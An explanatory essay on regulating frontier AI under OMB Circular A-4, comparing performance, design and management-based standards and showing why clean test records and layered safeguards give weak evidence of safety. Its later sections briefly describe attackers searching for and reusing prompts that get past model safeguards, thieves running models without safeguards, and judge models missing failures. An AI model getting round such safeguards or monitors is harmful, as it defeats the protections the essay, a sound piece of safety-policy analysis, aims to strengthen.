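# Can frontier AI be regulated by performance standards when catastrophic outcomes cannot be measured in advance?

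## What Circular A-4 prefers, and why frontier AI is a hard case

Circular A-4 is guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the US President, on how federal agencies should analyse the benefits and costs of proposed rules and their alternatives. OMB first issued it in September 2003, and that version is in force again after being briefly replaced. In a short passage on the form a rule should take, OMB says that performance standards are generally better than design standards. A *performance standard* sets an outcome or level that a firm must reach and lets the firm choose how to reach it. A *design standard* specifies the technology, feature or action the firm must adopt.

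Agencies can often follow this advice easily. An inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, for example. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is harder to regulate this way. The harms that would most justify a rule are catastrophes, and nobody can measure a catastrophe before it happens. An agency that wanted to regulate these models would have to measure something else or depart from OMB's preference and explain why.

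### Who applies the circular, and at what point

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which remains in force, requires agencies to do this analysis. The full version is for the largest rules, and *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* (Graham 2004) puts the threshold at an annual effect on the economy of roughly $100 million. A rule binding the largest AI developers would probably cross it. John Graham then ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the branch of OMB that reviews draft rules. The agency writes the analysis, and OIRA's staff examine it along with the draft rule before the agency publishes either.

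Until 2025 this review did not cover the independent regulatory agencies, commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission that Congress made partly independent of the President. President Trump's Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 extended it to them, but exempted the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy (Federal Register, 2025). OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains how the newly covered agencies should comply. So it now matters little to the analysis which agency might write a frontier AI rule, because OIRA would expect to review it.

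Under Circular A-4, an agency first explains why federal action is necessary, then sets out the alternatives, then estimates the benefits and costs of its proposal and the main alternatives. The choice between performance and design standards comes up in the second step, as one of several things the agency might vary. Others are the compliance date, the stringency, the method of enforcement, the treatment of small firms, and whether to use fees, tradable permits or disclosure in place of direct requirements.

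The whole list is subject to a more general instruction in Executive Order 12866, reprinted in OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), which directs agencies to select the approaches that maximise net benefits unless a statute requires something else. An agency should therefore choose a design standard if it has larger net benefits than the alternatives, whatever OMB's general view of design standards.

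### The passage and its one reason

In a short passage of the 2003 Circular A-4 headed "Performance Standards Rather than Design Standards", OMB defines performance standards as requirements expressed as outcomes, without specifying the means. It calls them "generally superior" to engineering or design standards because flexibility lets regulated parties reach the objective in the most cost-effective way. It tells agencies to weigh both the savings that this flexibility brings to regulated parties and the costs of assuring compliance "through monitoring or some other means".

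Suppose an agency wants two plants to halve their emissions. Scrubbers would achieve this for $10 million at each plant, but the second plant could make the same cut for $4 million by switching fuel. A design standard requiring scrubbers would cost the two firms $20 million, while a performance standard requiring only the halved emissions would cost them $14 million. If measuring emissions costs $1 million more than checking that the scrubbers are in place and running, the performance standard still saves $5 million overall. In general, the performance standard is cheaper whenever S > P − D, where S is what firms save through flexibility, and P and D are the costs of checking compliance with the performance standard and the design standard.

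The comparison assumes that both rules cut emissions by the same amount, and the agency can assume this only because an instrument in the chimney measures them. Without it, the second plant could switch to any fuel and claim success, so the firm could choose a method that is cheap because it does not work. The 2003 text treats monitoring as a cost to set against the savings, but its more basic role is to show whether the savings came at the expense of the outcome. If the outcome cannot be measured at any price, no figure can be given for P.

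### A presumption with two qualifiers

Executive Order 12866 similarly requires each agency to identify and assess alternative forms of regulation and, "to the extent feasible, specify performance objectives" rather than how firms must behave or comply.

Both texts allow exceptions. "Generally superior" describes the costs in most cases, so an agency can respond by showing that the case at hand is different. "To the extent feasible" limits a command, so an agency can respond that it cannot specify a workable performance objective. The order has no test of feasibility, although some statutes define when measurement is infeasible. Together, the two phrases create a presumption in favour of performance standards, and an agency needs a reason to depart from it.

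The presumption also has limited legal force. The circular is guidance, and Executive Order 12866 gives private parties no right to enforce the order in court. An AI developer therefore could not defeat a rule merely by showing that the agency chose a design standard.

Courts may impose a similar requirement. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) argue that the Administrative Procedure Act, under which judges set aside arbitrary rules, now requires agencies to consider costs, benefits and policy alternatives unless the governing statute forbids it. They cite a 2026 decision in which a federal court in Texas vacated a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger filings, in part because the commission had failed to consider less burdensome alternatives. Graham and Noe both served at OIRA from 2001 to 2006 and warn that this may bias them, and their larger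 claim, that the law is moving toward a general cost-benefit test, is partly a forecast. It is reasonably safe to draw the narrower conclusion that an agency that dictated particular means to AI developers should expect to explain, in writing and with evidence, why a rule about outcomes would not be adequate.

### The 2023 edition and its revocation

The text of the preference changed once and then reverted. The 2003 edition took effect for major proposed rules on January 1, 2004, and for major final rules a year later. OMB replaced that edition on November 9, 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the new edition applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules from January 1, 2025.

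On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192. Section 6(b) of the order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) directs OMB to revoke the 2023 edition of Circular A-4 and reinstate the edition of September 17, 2003. OMB's list of memoranda gives February 12, 2025, as the date of the memo that did so. By then, the 2023 edition had governed most final rules for about six weeks.

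In that edition OMB had changed the performance-standards passage in substance as well as in its heading.

| | 2003 text (in force) | 2023 text (revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Performance Standards Rather than Design Standards | Performance Standards and Design Standards |
| Strength of the preference | "generally superior" | "may be superior" |
| Condition | None stated | Outcomes are straightforward to measure, and someone will measure them by a reliable method |
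| Reasons | Flexibility lets firms comply at least cost | The same, plus room for innovation that may raise net benefits later |
| Compliance | Weigh the savings against the cost of assuring compliance | Compare the cost of assuring compliance under both kinds of standard, the likely degree of compliance, and the effect on net benefits |

In 2023, OMB also warned agencies against broad generalisations about which kind of standard is cheaper to enforce, since the answer depends on the context. The Regulatory Review's *OMB Should Promote Evidence-Based Regulatory Design* (2023) had criticised the draft's "blanket preference" for performance standards, arguing that design standards are sometimes essential and that the preference was hard to reconcile with the draft's own advice to estimate how far firms would comply. The final wording moved closer to that position, though the criticism may not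 have caused the change.

The difference between the editions is large for frontier AI. Under the 2023 wording, an agency could have noted that catastrophic harm is not straightforward to measure, and the preference for performance standards would not have applied. Under the 2003 wording, the preference applies, and the agency has to justify departing from it by showing either that its case is an exception to "generally" or that the costs of assuring compliance cancel out the savings.

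The revocation is weak evidence that anyone at OMB rejected the measurement condition on its merits, because Section 6(b) revokes the whole edition, including its appendices and accompanying documents. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the draft, describes concerns that were mostly about discount rates, the distribution of benefits and costs, and the definition of market failure. An agency today cannot cite the 2023 passage as current guidance, but it can still make the same argument in its own words.

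OMB's later memoranda on regulation address other matters. Its *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) covers the section containing the order's ten-for-one rule, which requires an agency proposing a new regulation to identify ten existing ones for elimination. An October 2025 memo set presumptive deadlines of 28 and 14 days for OIRA's review of deregulatory actions, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025), but this faster track would not help a new AI safety rule. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to June 24, 2026, includes no further memo on Circular A-4, so the 2003 wording appears to be in effect as of October 2026.

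### Why frontier AI fits badly

A *catastrophic outcome* is harm on the scale of mass casualties or comparable damage, so rare or unprecedented that no record of its frequency exists. The usual example is a model that gives a small group the help it needs to make and release a dangerous pathogen. A rule could state the required outcome, for instance that no model shall contribute to such an event. But a regulator could establish a breach only after people had died, and a clean record until then would be weak evidence of safety, because a model with a small but unacceptable risk would also be likely to go a long time without causing a disaster.

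Regulators could look beforehand at the result of an *evaluation*, a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might question a model about laboratory technique, have it try to break into a simulated computer network, or try to persuade it to comply with dangerous requests. Each result serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters.

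Performance standards outside AI also use proxies. In its 2023 advice on measuring effectiveness, OMB preferred final outcomes, such as lives saved, to intermediate ones, such as tons of pollution reduced or crashes avoided, but many ordinary standards limit the intermediate kind. An emission limit, for example, caps the amount of pollutant released rather than the deaths it causes. Regulators accept this because epidemiologists have compared illness at different levels of exposure and can estimate, within some margin, how much harm a ton of pollutant does. There are no cases to compare for a catastrophe that has never happened, so regulators need some other basis for inferring the probability of mass harm from a test result.

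No federal agency appears to have proposed a rule that sets a safety standard for frontier models, and so there appears to be no Circular A-4 analysis of one to consult. Any such rule is hypothetical for now. If an agency did write one and chose to dictate means, its defence would probably run like this:

1. A performance standard needs an outcome that someone can check. Without a check, the flexibility that OMB values gives firms no reason to choose methods that work.
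2. Nobody can check for a catastrophic outcome in advance, and checking afterwards comes too late to protect anyone.
3. Evaluations are only proxies. They measure what a model does under test, and no record of past catastrophes connects those results to the probability of harm.
4. Only rules about means are therefore usable, and an agency is justified in departing from the preference for performance standards.

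The fourth step is the most open to challenge. It follows from the other three only if a proxy can never serve as the outcome in a performance standard, and if a regulator who gives up on outcomes can only write rules about means. Emission limits already cast doubt on the first condition.

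## The kinds of standard, told apart

In practice, few rules are purely performance standards or purely design standards, and one common kind of rule fits neither description well. A regulator who stops regulating outcomes therefore does not necessarily have to dictate techniques to firms.

### Seeing in the dark

In May 1981 Patricia Wood was left quadriplegic when the 1976 Chevrolet Blazer she was riding in hit a tree. She was not wearing her seat belt, and she sued General Motors, arguing among other things that the car should have had air bags. The Blazer complied with the relevant federal safety standard, which was issued under a statute that authorises performance standards rather than design standards. As Campbell (1988) explained for the appeals court in *Wood v. General Motors Corp*, that standard gave manufacturers three options. Two required "passive" protection, which works without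 the passenger doing anything, and let manufacturers choose the device. The third required lap and shoulder belts with a warning system, so a carmaker could comply with a standard issued under a performance statute by installing specified equipment.

The court sided with General Motors on the air-bag claim because a verdict for Wood would in effect have created a state air-bag standard that conflicted with the federal one. Students of regulation know the case better for an aside, quoted in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), that the line between performance and design standards is unclear in practice. A rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark, the court said, is not very different from a rule that cars must have lights.

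Montgomery and colleagues answer that infrared equipment may one day be cheaper than lights. Both points can be right. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, explains that if firms can currently reach a required end in only one way, a rule about the end gives them no more flexibility than a rule about the means. A rule's flexibility therefore depends on the available technology as well as on its wording. Once someone sells a workable infrared system, the rule about seeing in the dark will allow more options than the rule about lights, even if the regulator has changed neither.

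*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) describes a 2002 Harvard workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen agencies discussed how performance-based rules work. Participants came to see performance and design standards as two ends of a range, with each rule placed by how much discretion it leaves the firm. A rule about the performance of a single pump states an outcome but may leave the firm almost nothing to decide. A rule that sets an overall safety level for a nuclear plant seems to leave much more discretion, but that discretion shrinks if the regulator also prescribes the computer modelling the operator must use to show compliance.

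Design standards can also move toward the middle. An agency can require a particular design but add an equivalency clause, which lets a firm do something else if it shows that the result is as good. Some rules combine design and performance requirements. The Federal Railroad Administration, for example, requires passenger cars to have structures that absorb energy in a crash and specifies how much energy they must absorb in crash tests.

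Hemenway's *Performance VS Design Standards* (1980), written for the National Bureau of Standards, then the federal measurement laboratory, compared the two kinds of standard from an economic perspective. According to Montgomery and colleagues, Hemenway identified three essential parts of a performance standard: a requirement, a criterion and a test. The requirement states the rule's aim in words. The criterion, or *pass mark*, is the limit that a result must meet. The test, or *test procedure*, is the prescribed method for finding out whether the product meets that limit.

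For night driving, the requirement might be that the driver can see in the dark. The pass mark might be that she can make out a pedestrian at 100 metres, and the test procedure might specify the road, the pedestrian's clothing and the weather. Each part can reduce the firm's discretion. If the procedure measured the brightness of a beam on the road instead of what the driver sees, an infrared system would fail, and the rule would in effect require lights.

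### Two questions that place a rule

A single range from performance to design captures how much a rule leaves to the firm. It does not capture how much of the problem the rule covers. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, which has to write rules against rare and severe accidents, asked the US National Academies to study how regulators should choose among designs. The committee's 2018 report sets out its scheme in a chapter of definitions, the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. Two questions place any rule:

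1. Does it command a means or an end? A means is an action, such as using a technology or following a practice. An end is a result that the firm must achieve or avoid.
2. Does it address one link in the causal chain, or the ultimate problem? The committee calls rules about one link "micro" and rules about the whole problem "macro".

Car safety shows the second distinction. The ultimate problem is death and injury in crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly approaches it through hundreds of separate standards, such as those for lighting, braking and stability, each addressing one contributor to the problem. Regulators issue micro rules in bundles because no single rule is meant to solve the whole problem.

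The two questions give four types of rule, shown here with one of the committee's examples for each.

| | The rule commands a means | The rule commands an end |
|---|---|---|
| **It addresses one link in the chain** | Micro-means: install a particular type of valve | Micro-ends: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit |
| **It addresses the ultimate problem** | Macro-means: set up and run a safety management programme | Macro-ends: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

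"Design standard" usually means a micro-means rule, and "performance standard" usually means a micro-ends rule. Macro-ends rules include general duties and legal liability for harm.

The macro-means rule is more commonly called the *management-based standard*. It requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and follow the plan, but does not fix the plan's content. Such rules usually list the parts a compliant system must have. A firm may have to analyse its risks, compare ways of reducing them, adopt the ones it prefers, train its staff, keep records and audit the system periodically. It need not adopt any particular safety technology or bring its risk below any particular level. But it must manage its risks in this way, so the committee classes the rule as one about means.

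Regulators often call management rules "performance-based", which causes much confusion. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), an essay by a member of the committee and its staff director, treats the label as wrong because these rules do not require firms to show any reduction in the risk of a major incident. The essay adds that firms would find such a reduction particularly hard to demonstrate where the incidents are rare and complex. Anyone who hears that an AI law should be "performance-based" therefore needs to find out whether the speaker wants developers to reach an outcome or to run a process.

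### From "be safe" to a number

Montgomery or one of her co-authors often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe". That standard leaves every choice to the firm, but gives neither the firm nor an inspector a way to tell whether the firm has complied.

Regulators can make such a command more specific in two ways, which are easily confused. The first is to word it more precisely. Coglianese and colleagues compare two possible rules for plants beside a railway line. Under one, vegetation must not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility. Under the other, it must stay at least three feet from the track. An inspector has to use judgement to enforce the first rule but can enforce the second with a tape measure. Low, well-watered shrubs two feet from the track might satisfy the first rule and break the second, even though they endanger nobody.

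Regulators can also pick a target further from the ultimate goal. A rule against injuries in air crashes targets the goal directly, whereas a rule that aircraft must have enough engine power to climb quickly to cruising altitude covers one contributor to it. Under the narrower rule, the manufacturer has less freedom because it cannot make up for a weak engine with another safety measure.

A rule can be precise without being narrow. NHTSA's fuel-economy rules set a figure for the average of a manufacturer's whole fleet, but the National Academies committee describes them as aimed at the ultimate goal because they leave weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the manufacturer. Whether a rule counts as micro or macro also depends on how one describes the goal. Someone whose main concern is climate change would call fuel economy an intermediate step.

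The fuel-economy rules also help explain why most macro-ends rules behave like liability. An agency can measure a fleet's fuel economy while the cars are on sale and act on the figure, but it cannot measure whether a ship will have an accident next year. If a rule requires only that a firm avoid accidents, the regulator usually has to wait for one before it can show a breach. Until then, the rule affects the firm only through the penalty the firm expects to pay.

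That can be enough to change behaviour. The committee's example is a wet-floor sign, which liability for falls can lead maintenance staff to put out even without a rule about signs. Some general duties can also be enforced before anyone is hurt. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires workplaces free from recognised hazards that are "causing or likely to cause" death or serious physical harm, and an inspector can sometimes see such a hazard in advance where people agree on what the hazards look like.

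Liability is much weaker against catastrophes. The committee notes that firms may believe an accident will not happen to them. It also notes that bankruptcy limits what they can lose. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average it prevents $500 million of harm a year, ten times its cost. But if the firm could pay out at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution reduces the damages it expects to pay by only $25 million a year. A firm that considered only its liability would not pay for the precaution. The committee concludes that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm can be catastrophic. Coglianese's slides on the report add that such penalties may still serve as a backstop to other rules.

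A numerical limit on a nearer target avoids the wait, but the regulator must know what number to choose. Coglianese and colleagues point out that even for ordinary pollutants, the relationship between exposure and illness is sometimes too poorly understood to determine the best limit.

### Seven candidate rules for frontier AI

The National Academies committee studied pipelines and offshore oil and gas. The table below applies its two questions to seven rules a regulator might write for frontier AI. The placements extend the committee's scheme, and some are debatable.

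| Candidate rule | Type | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| A model must not cause or contribute to mass casualties | Macro-ends | Nothing conclusive beforehand. After a disaster, whether the model contributed to it |
| The yearly probability that a model contributes to mass casualties must stay below a stated number | Macro-ends | The developer's calculation, including its assumptions about how the harm could come about |
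| A model's score on a named test of dangerous capability must stay below a limit | Micro-ends | The score, preferably by running the test again |
| A model's safeguards must withstand a stated effort by expert testers, such as 500 hours of attempts to get past them | Micro-ends | Who the testers were, how long they tried, and whether any of them succeeded |
| Developers must remove certain data before training | Micro-means | The training data, or the records of how the developer filtered it |
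| Developers must run a named test before release and report the result | Micro-means | That the developer ran the test as prescribed and reported the result accurately. No score would breach the rule |
| Developers must write a safety framework and follow it | Macro-means | That the framework has the required parts, and that the developer's records show it did what the framework says |

The rule against mass casualties is the AI version of "be safe". Defining mass casualties more precisely, for instance as more than 1,000 deaths, would help a court after a disaster, but an inspector would still have nothing to measure before release.

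The probability limit also addresses the ultimate problem, and it at least gives the inspector a document to examine. But that document states a *calculated risk*, a probability derived from a model of how a system fails instead of from a count of failures. Coglianese and colleagues distinguish standards based on measurement, such as the reading from a smokestack monitor, from those based on prediction, such as a simulation of a nuclear plant. They report that regulators have to rely on prediction for rare catastrophes. One workshop participant worried that this invites "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm builds or interprets its own model so that its plans look safe.

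The two micro-ends rules give the inspector something to observe before release, but each covers only one step in a longer chain. For a pathogen attack, someone has to want to do it, obtain a capable model, get past its safeguards, receive help that makes a real difference, and then make and release the pathogen. The limit on the test score addresses how much help the model could give. The rule about expert testers addresses whether an attacker could get that help from the model as the developer offers it. A developer might easily pass the expert testing and still lose the model to a thief, who could run it without the safeguards. A regulator who relied on micro-ends rules would need several, as NHTSA does for cars. The regulator would also need to understand the chain well enough to choose the right steps to test, which NHTSA has been able to learn from a great many crashes.

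The rule on training data shows how small changes in wording can move a rule along the range. An order to delete every paper on a published list is a rule about means. If the rule instead said that no more than one document in a million may concern methods for making pathogens more dangerous, it would set an end, although a very narrow one, and developers could choose their own filters. An equivalency clause would loosen the original rule further by letting a developer keep the data if it showed that its model did no better on a test of dangerous biology than a similar model trained without that data. The score limit can tighten just as the rule about seeing in the dark does. If removing data were the only way to keep scores below the limit, developers would have no more choice than under a rule that required removal.

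Under the committee's scheme, a rule that requires a test but sets no pass mark counts as regulating means, because the scheme's examples of means include required observations and measurements. It is harder to say whether such a rule is also a design standard as Circular A-4 uses the term.

Unlike the other six, the safety-framework rule lets the developer write much of what the inspector will check. The inspector checks whether the developer tests a model as often as its framework says it will, whether that is every three months or every two years. A regulator can limit this freedom by specifying what a framework must contain, but each addition brings the rule closer to an ordinary set of instructions. The committee also puts rules that require a *safety case* in this category. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

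### The category that Circular A-4 lacks

OMB's passage on performance standards gives agencies two options, performance standards and design standards, and a management-based standard fits neither. It is not a performance standard because it requires no outcome. On a literal reading, it could be a design standard because it tells firms to take specified actions. But firms under a management-based standard still choose their own safety measures, so OMB's objection about cost applies only to the required paperwork, staff and audits.

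Scholars also disagree on where to put these rules. The National Academies committee counts them as means and notes that they are prescriptive in the ordinary sense. Montgomery and colleagues place them outside the range, along with disclosure requirements and voluntary programmes. The committee's placement is more useful to an agency because it makes clear that nobody has promised a result. If an agency accepted the label "performance-based" for a rule about safety frameworks, it might credit the rule with a reduction in risk that no developer is obliged to achieve. The rule would then have the same weakness as an emission standard with no monitor in the chimney, because the inspector would confirm only that the developer had followed its own plan. How far this happens in practice has to be judged from evidence in other industries.

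Taxes and tradable permits, which OMB lists as a separate alternative, leave an agency with the same measurement problem. The National Academies committee classes both as micro-ends rules because what a firm owes, or how many permits it needs, depends on a measured output. A tax on catastrophic risk would therefore require measuring that risk, just as a limit would.

OMB's preference for performance standards, which a management rule does not fit, is less secure than its wording suggests. Coglianese and colleagues looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds by asking the workshop participants, searching the literature, and querying an international mailing list, and they found none. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) still described the case for such standards as largely theoretical. OMB may still be right, and the example of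 the two plants and their scrubbers shows why the theory is persuasive where someone can measure the outcome. But an agency has little evidence for deciding how strongly the preference should count against a rule that OMB's passage does not describe.

An agency can also use more than one type of standard. The National Academies committee found that regulators tend to combine management rules with micro rules aimed at particular sources of risk. In one rulemaking, an AI regulator could require a safety framework, cap the score on one dangerous capability and order developers to remove one category of data. The agency would have to justify each requirement separately, and OMB's usual objection to design standards would apply in full only to the order about data.

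## Setting a limit on a risk that has never been observed

One candidate rule would limit the yearly probability that a model contributes to mass casualties. Engineers already work to similar limits for reactors, airliners and rockets. A developer would need evidence that the probability is low enough, and even the most obvious kind, a long record without a failure, is weaker than most people expect.

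### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run a system n times. Each run has the same probability p of failing, and the runs are independent, so the result of one does not help anyone predict another. The chance of seeing no failures at all is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Even an unsafe system will sometimes get through a short test by luck, so statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean record would become surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore the value that solves

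(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 runs without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The system may never fail, but 100 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 40.

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies continuously would still take about 340 years.

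AI developers can collect trials much faster than that. A standard might require that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, do something seriously harmful in fewer than one run in a million. Testers would need 3 million runs without such behavior to support that claim, which a large developer could probably manage. But if customers then start a billion runs a day, the standard would still allow about 1,000 seriously harmful runs a day.

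In general, to show that a deployment will produce fewer than one failure on average, testers need three times as many clean runs as the deployment will contain. At a billion runs a day, they would need 3 billion clean test runs to cover one day and more than a trillion to cover a year.

### What software engineers found

Engineers faced this problem when they began using computers to control aircraft and shut down reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. To see one failure, testers would typically need more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

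They then looked for shortcuts, one of which is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

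Further testing improves reliability less and less, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and those that rarely cause failures remain. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give test data from a command and control system in which almost twelve times as much testing raised the average running time between failures by a factor of less than four. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A developer who patches an AI model after each successful attack should expect similar diminishing returns, since testers tend to find the easiest attacks first.

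Another shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion inputs. Butler and Finelli show that the whole gain in reliability depends on independence. If the failures aren't independent and the system receives one input per second, its chance of failing within an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

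Experiments gave little support for the assumption that versions fail independently. In the best-known one, which Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams writing the versions never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

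The same mistake is easy to make with AI safeguards. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, screens the requests with one filter, and screens the answers with another. If each layer misses one dangerous request in 1,000, multiplying the three rates gives a one-in-a-billion chance that a request gets past all of them. But if a request that gets past one layer has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of the others, the true chance is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference.

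A regulator would need a great deal of general confidence in a developer to make up for thin test data. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and revises it as evidence arrives, to calculate how much. If the observer starts with no information, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, the observer must essentially have believed it before testing began.

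A good track record gives only modest support for believing that a new product meets a safety requirement. If n earlier products all met it, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of doing so. Even if all ten earlier products met the requirement, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh falls short. The support is weaker for catastrophic risk from AI, because nobody could have verified that the first ten models met the requirement, only that no disaster had happened yet.

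Both papers are more than thirty years old, and computing has since become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic message still held, although engineers could by then simulate far more operation. They argued that as the number of trials grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. The second doubt matters a great deal for AI agents, because another model may have to judge millions of transcripts. If the judge detects only one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean runs is 30/n instead of 3/n. Developers can estimate the judge's miss rate by planting known failures, but the failures they know how to plant may be the easiest to detect.

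In the 2011 article they also objected to a common reading of their work, that software can never be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had not proposed a fixed limit. The failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Butler and Finelli noted that if a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. So a narrow AI system that makes a few well-defined decisions might be testable to a high standard, but a general-purpose model that takes a billion varied requests a day would be much harder to test.

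### Adversaries, new models and new uses

The 3/n bound also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of later runs. Littlewood and Strigini require this for any prediction from test data. For frontier AI, this assumption fails in several ways.

Attackers do not choose their inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in 10 billion gets past a model's safeguards. Random testing would almost never find such a prompt, and ordinary customers sending a billion prompts a day might take ten days to hit one. An attacker who finds one by searching for it can reuse it and publish it for others. For that attacker, the probability that the safeguards fail has risen from one in 10 billion to nearly 100%, although the model has not changed.

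Testers can also overestimate how many independent trials they have. If they run each of 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times, they have 3 million runs. But if the danger lies in particular scenarios, the sample size is only 3,000, and the bound on the share of dangerous scenarios is about one in 1,000.

An old model's record is much less useful for judging a new model. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even a small repair to a program can introduce a worse fault, and engineers can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time. Training a new model changes far more than a repair does. Engineers in other fields argue that a new design is safe because it differs little from a proven one, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. No accepted measure exists for AI models either, so it is hard to say how much of the old model's record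 should count towards the new one.

New uses cause the same difficulty even when the model doesn't change. Littlewood and Strigini note that operating systems were much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody could use tests in one setting to predict failures in another. Similarly, a million conversations about chemistry homework without incident would be poor evidence that a model is safe once a customer connects it to laboratory equipment.

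### How nuclear regulators calculate what they cannot count

Nuclear regulators cannot rely on an accident-free record either. To show from experience alone that core damage occurs less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, a country with 100 reactors would need 300 years without such an accident. Engineers instead calculate the figure using probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, trace how safety systems and operators might fail to stop it, and estimate the probability of each step.

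Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in 20 years. Its backup generators then fail to start one time in 1,000, and when that happens, operators fail to restore power soon enough in one case out of ten. Multiplying the three figures gives one accident of this type in 200,000 years. Analysts do the same for every other sequence they can identify and add up the results to get the *core damage frequency*. They can make this estimate without having observed a meltdown, because power cuts and generator failures happen often enough to count.

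The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, set goals for these calculated risks in a 1986 policy. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For fatal cancer, the limit is 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. These health objectives come to roughly one prompt death a year per 2 million people and one cancer death a year per 500,000.

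Because these risks are hard to work with directly, analysts of conventional water-cooled reactors use surrogate frequencies of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains how these surrogates follow from the health objectives. The safety goals guide the NRC's decisions, but a plant does not break the law just because its calculated risk exceeds them.

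NRC's *Background and Staff Guidance on Performance-Based Regulation* gives four attributes of a performance-based rule:

1. Measurable, calculable or objectively observable parameters exist for monitoring performance, or someone can develop them.
2. The same is true of objective criteria for judging performance.
3. Licensees have flexibility in how they meet the criteria.
4. Missing a criterion is undesirable but does not by itself create an immediate safety concern.

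Because the NRC includes "calculable" parameters, a calculated risk can in principle serve as the outcome. OMB's passage on performance standards does not mention this possibility.

The fourth attribute matters most for catastrophes. For example, a reactor's containment building must not leak more than a stated amount in a pressure test. If it does, the operator has failed the criterion, but nobody has been harmed and there is time for a repair. If the rule instead prohibited releasing radiation in an accident, a violation would leave no time for a repair. Under the NRC's guidance, staff therefore identify the safety margins before they choose which parameters to regulate.

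Some critics think the NRC's own health objectives fail these tests. *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, argues that the objectives are neither measurable nor calculable in a way that suits a performance-based rule. The paper describes a study of cancer near nuclear plants that ended early because it was unlikely to give definitive results. Researchers would have had to follow millions of people for decades to detect extra cancers at the level of the objectives. The institute prefers radiation dose limits, engineering standards and surveillance requirements.

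The argument is strong on measurement but weaker on calculation. Analysts do calculate these risks, and the dispute is over whether the results are reliable enough for a regulator to enforce. But the critics are right that nobody can directly check the final health outcome, even in the field with the longest experience of calculating risk.

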